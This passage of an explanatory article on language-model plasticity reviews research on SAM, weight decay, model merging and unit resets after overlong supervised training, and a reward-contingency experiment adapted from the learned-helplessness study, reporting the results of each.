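SAM takes about twice as much computation per step, so Watts and colleagues also tested using it only at the end of training. They took a one-billion-parameter OLMo model already pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it with SAM on 50 billion more. Compared with the standard optimizer, this reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on one set of mathematics problems and by 22% after fine-tuning on another, but it did not help after fine-tuning on music data. These experiments mostly test whether models keep old abilities while learning new ones, so they are not direct evidence that SAM prevents the slowdown in Zyphra's models.

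Stronger weight decay gave better results on new tasks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1, but the best value tested for reasoning tasks was 1.0 in models pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 in a billion-parameter model pre-trained on 140 tokens per parameter.

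The weight decay that worked best after fine-tuning was not always best for pre-training. At 140 tokens per parameter, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pre-training loss from 2.609 to 2.621, and raising it to 1.0 increased the loss to 2.706. The models trained with the two higher values still did better after fine-tuning than the one trained with 0.1. Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made information easier for simple classifiers to read from the models' activations, simplified some attention patterns and reduced overfitting, any of which might explain the benefit.

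They define plasticity by performance after fine-tuning, not by learning speed, so a model that starts with more useful representations can count as more plastic even if it learns no faster. They also warn that in very large or heavily trained models, the lower pre-training loss that comes with weaker weight decay may matter more than plasticity. In the grammar experiment, weight decay made unused representations disappear sooner, so it may speed up the loss of old skills even as it helps a model learn new tasks.

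### Repairing a model after too much supervised training

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to restore a model's ability to benefit from reinforcement learning. They trained EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on a mathematics dataset for either 2 or 32 passes. They then trained both versions with GRPO and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks and three others. The overall score in the table is the mean of the mathematics average and the average on the other three.

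| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Overall score before | Overall score after | Mathematics after | Other tests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 17.5 | 12.2 |
| 32 passes, then merging | Not reported | 17.0 | 19.3 | 14.8 |
| 32 passes, then merging and resets | 5.4 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 15.3 |

The longer supervised training gave the model slightly better scores at first, but its rewards then improved less during reinforcement learning. The longer training also made the model overconfident, with an average entropy of 0.024 per token compared with 0.184 after 2 passes. The Atari agent that stopped learning had almost no gradient left, but the overtrained model had larger gradients than the 2-pass model. Its weights nevertheless moved less during reinforcement learning.

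To repair the model, Liu and colleagues merged it with the original:

merged weight = α × fine-tuned weight + (1 − α) × original weight.

Setting α to 0.5 halves every change that supervised training made. The researchers then identified the units that contributed most to the overconfident predictions and restored their original weights. Continual backpropagation instead replaces the units that contribute least and gives the replacements random weights.

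Merging alone closed the gap in the overall score, and the resets added half a point. The repaired model had the lowest score before reinforcement learning and the highest afterwards, although it was still slightly behind the 2-pass model in mathematics. Resetting four times as many units per token lowered the final score from 17.5 to 15.6. Keeping more of the fine-tuned weights tended to help in mathematics but hurt results on the other tests.

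The results were less clear for Qwen3-8B, which learned to use software tools to help simulated customers. After reinforcement learning, the overtrained version succeeded in 70.3% of retail tasks, compared with 78.3% for the moderately trained version and 77.0% for the repaired one. But it did best on airline tasks, succeeding in 19.9%, compared with 16.1% for the moderately trained version and 17.5% for the repaired one.

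Developers can use this repair only if they still have the original model. The experiment also compares only models given different amounts of supervised training. It does not include the original model trained by reinforcement learning alone, so it does not show that the overtrained model was in a specialization trap.

### Rewards that depend on a model's answers

Training can also make a model better at learning, and how rewards are assigned may affect whether it does. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) adapts a 1967 experiment in which pairs of dogs received identical electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end the shocks by pressing a panel, but its partner had no control over them. Most of the partners later failed to learn to escape shocks, even when escape was possible.

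Schulz adapted the dog experiment to two identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters. The copies played a game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy received a reward 90% of the time for answering B and then A, and 10% of the time for any other answer. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 updates, both copies learned a new game with different answer tokens.

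Copies whose rewards had depended on their answers learned the new game faster in all eight pairs. Averaged over the course of training, their expected reward rose by 4.0 percentage points more than their partners'. Both groups reached about the same final performance.

Schulz added reference copies that did not learn from rewards in the first game, to test whether control over rewards had helped one copy or lack of control had harmed the other. In a new set of pairs, copies with control gained 3.8 points more than the reference copies. Their partners, which lacked control, gained 0.6 points more than the reference copies, a difference that was not clearly different from zero. If the reference copies count as fresh learners, the partners were not in a specialization trap, and the copies with control had benefited from their earlier training.

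Much of this benefit may have come from practice, because copies with control soon gave the rewarded answer almost every time. When Schulz trained other copies to imitate those answers without the rewards, these copies gained 3.4 points more than the reference copies. In a further experiment, both copies in each pair therefore received the same prewritten answers and the same number of rewards. For one copy, the rewards always followed B and then A, while for the other they were unrelated to the answers. The copy with consistent rewards later learned a three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, and its probability of a correct answer was on average 8.7 percentage points higher.

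This is strong evidence that how rewards are assigned can affect later learning, but it does not show that control itself is the cause. Consistent rewards repeatedly push the weights in the same direction, and Schulz leaves open whether other consistent training would have the same effect. The experiment with prewritten answers had no reference copies either, so its result could reflect a benefit of consistent rewards, harm from random ones, or both.

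The copies' answers before the new game did not reliably predict which copy would learn faster. On two of the four answer sequences tested in the first experiment, the copies with control started behind their partners and then overtook them. Schulz could still predict the advantage from the weights by calculating how a small training step would change each copy's answers. Swapping that information between the two copies reversed the prediction.

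Schulz tested only two small models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, on simple games in which they already knew the rewarded answer. Developers often train models with noisy graders, whose scores depend only partly on the answer. Schulz suggests that this noise might also slow later learning. Researchers could test this by assigning rewards at random for a growing share of the prompts in a real training run, then measuring how fast the model learns its next task.
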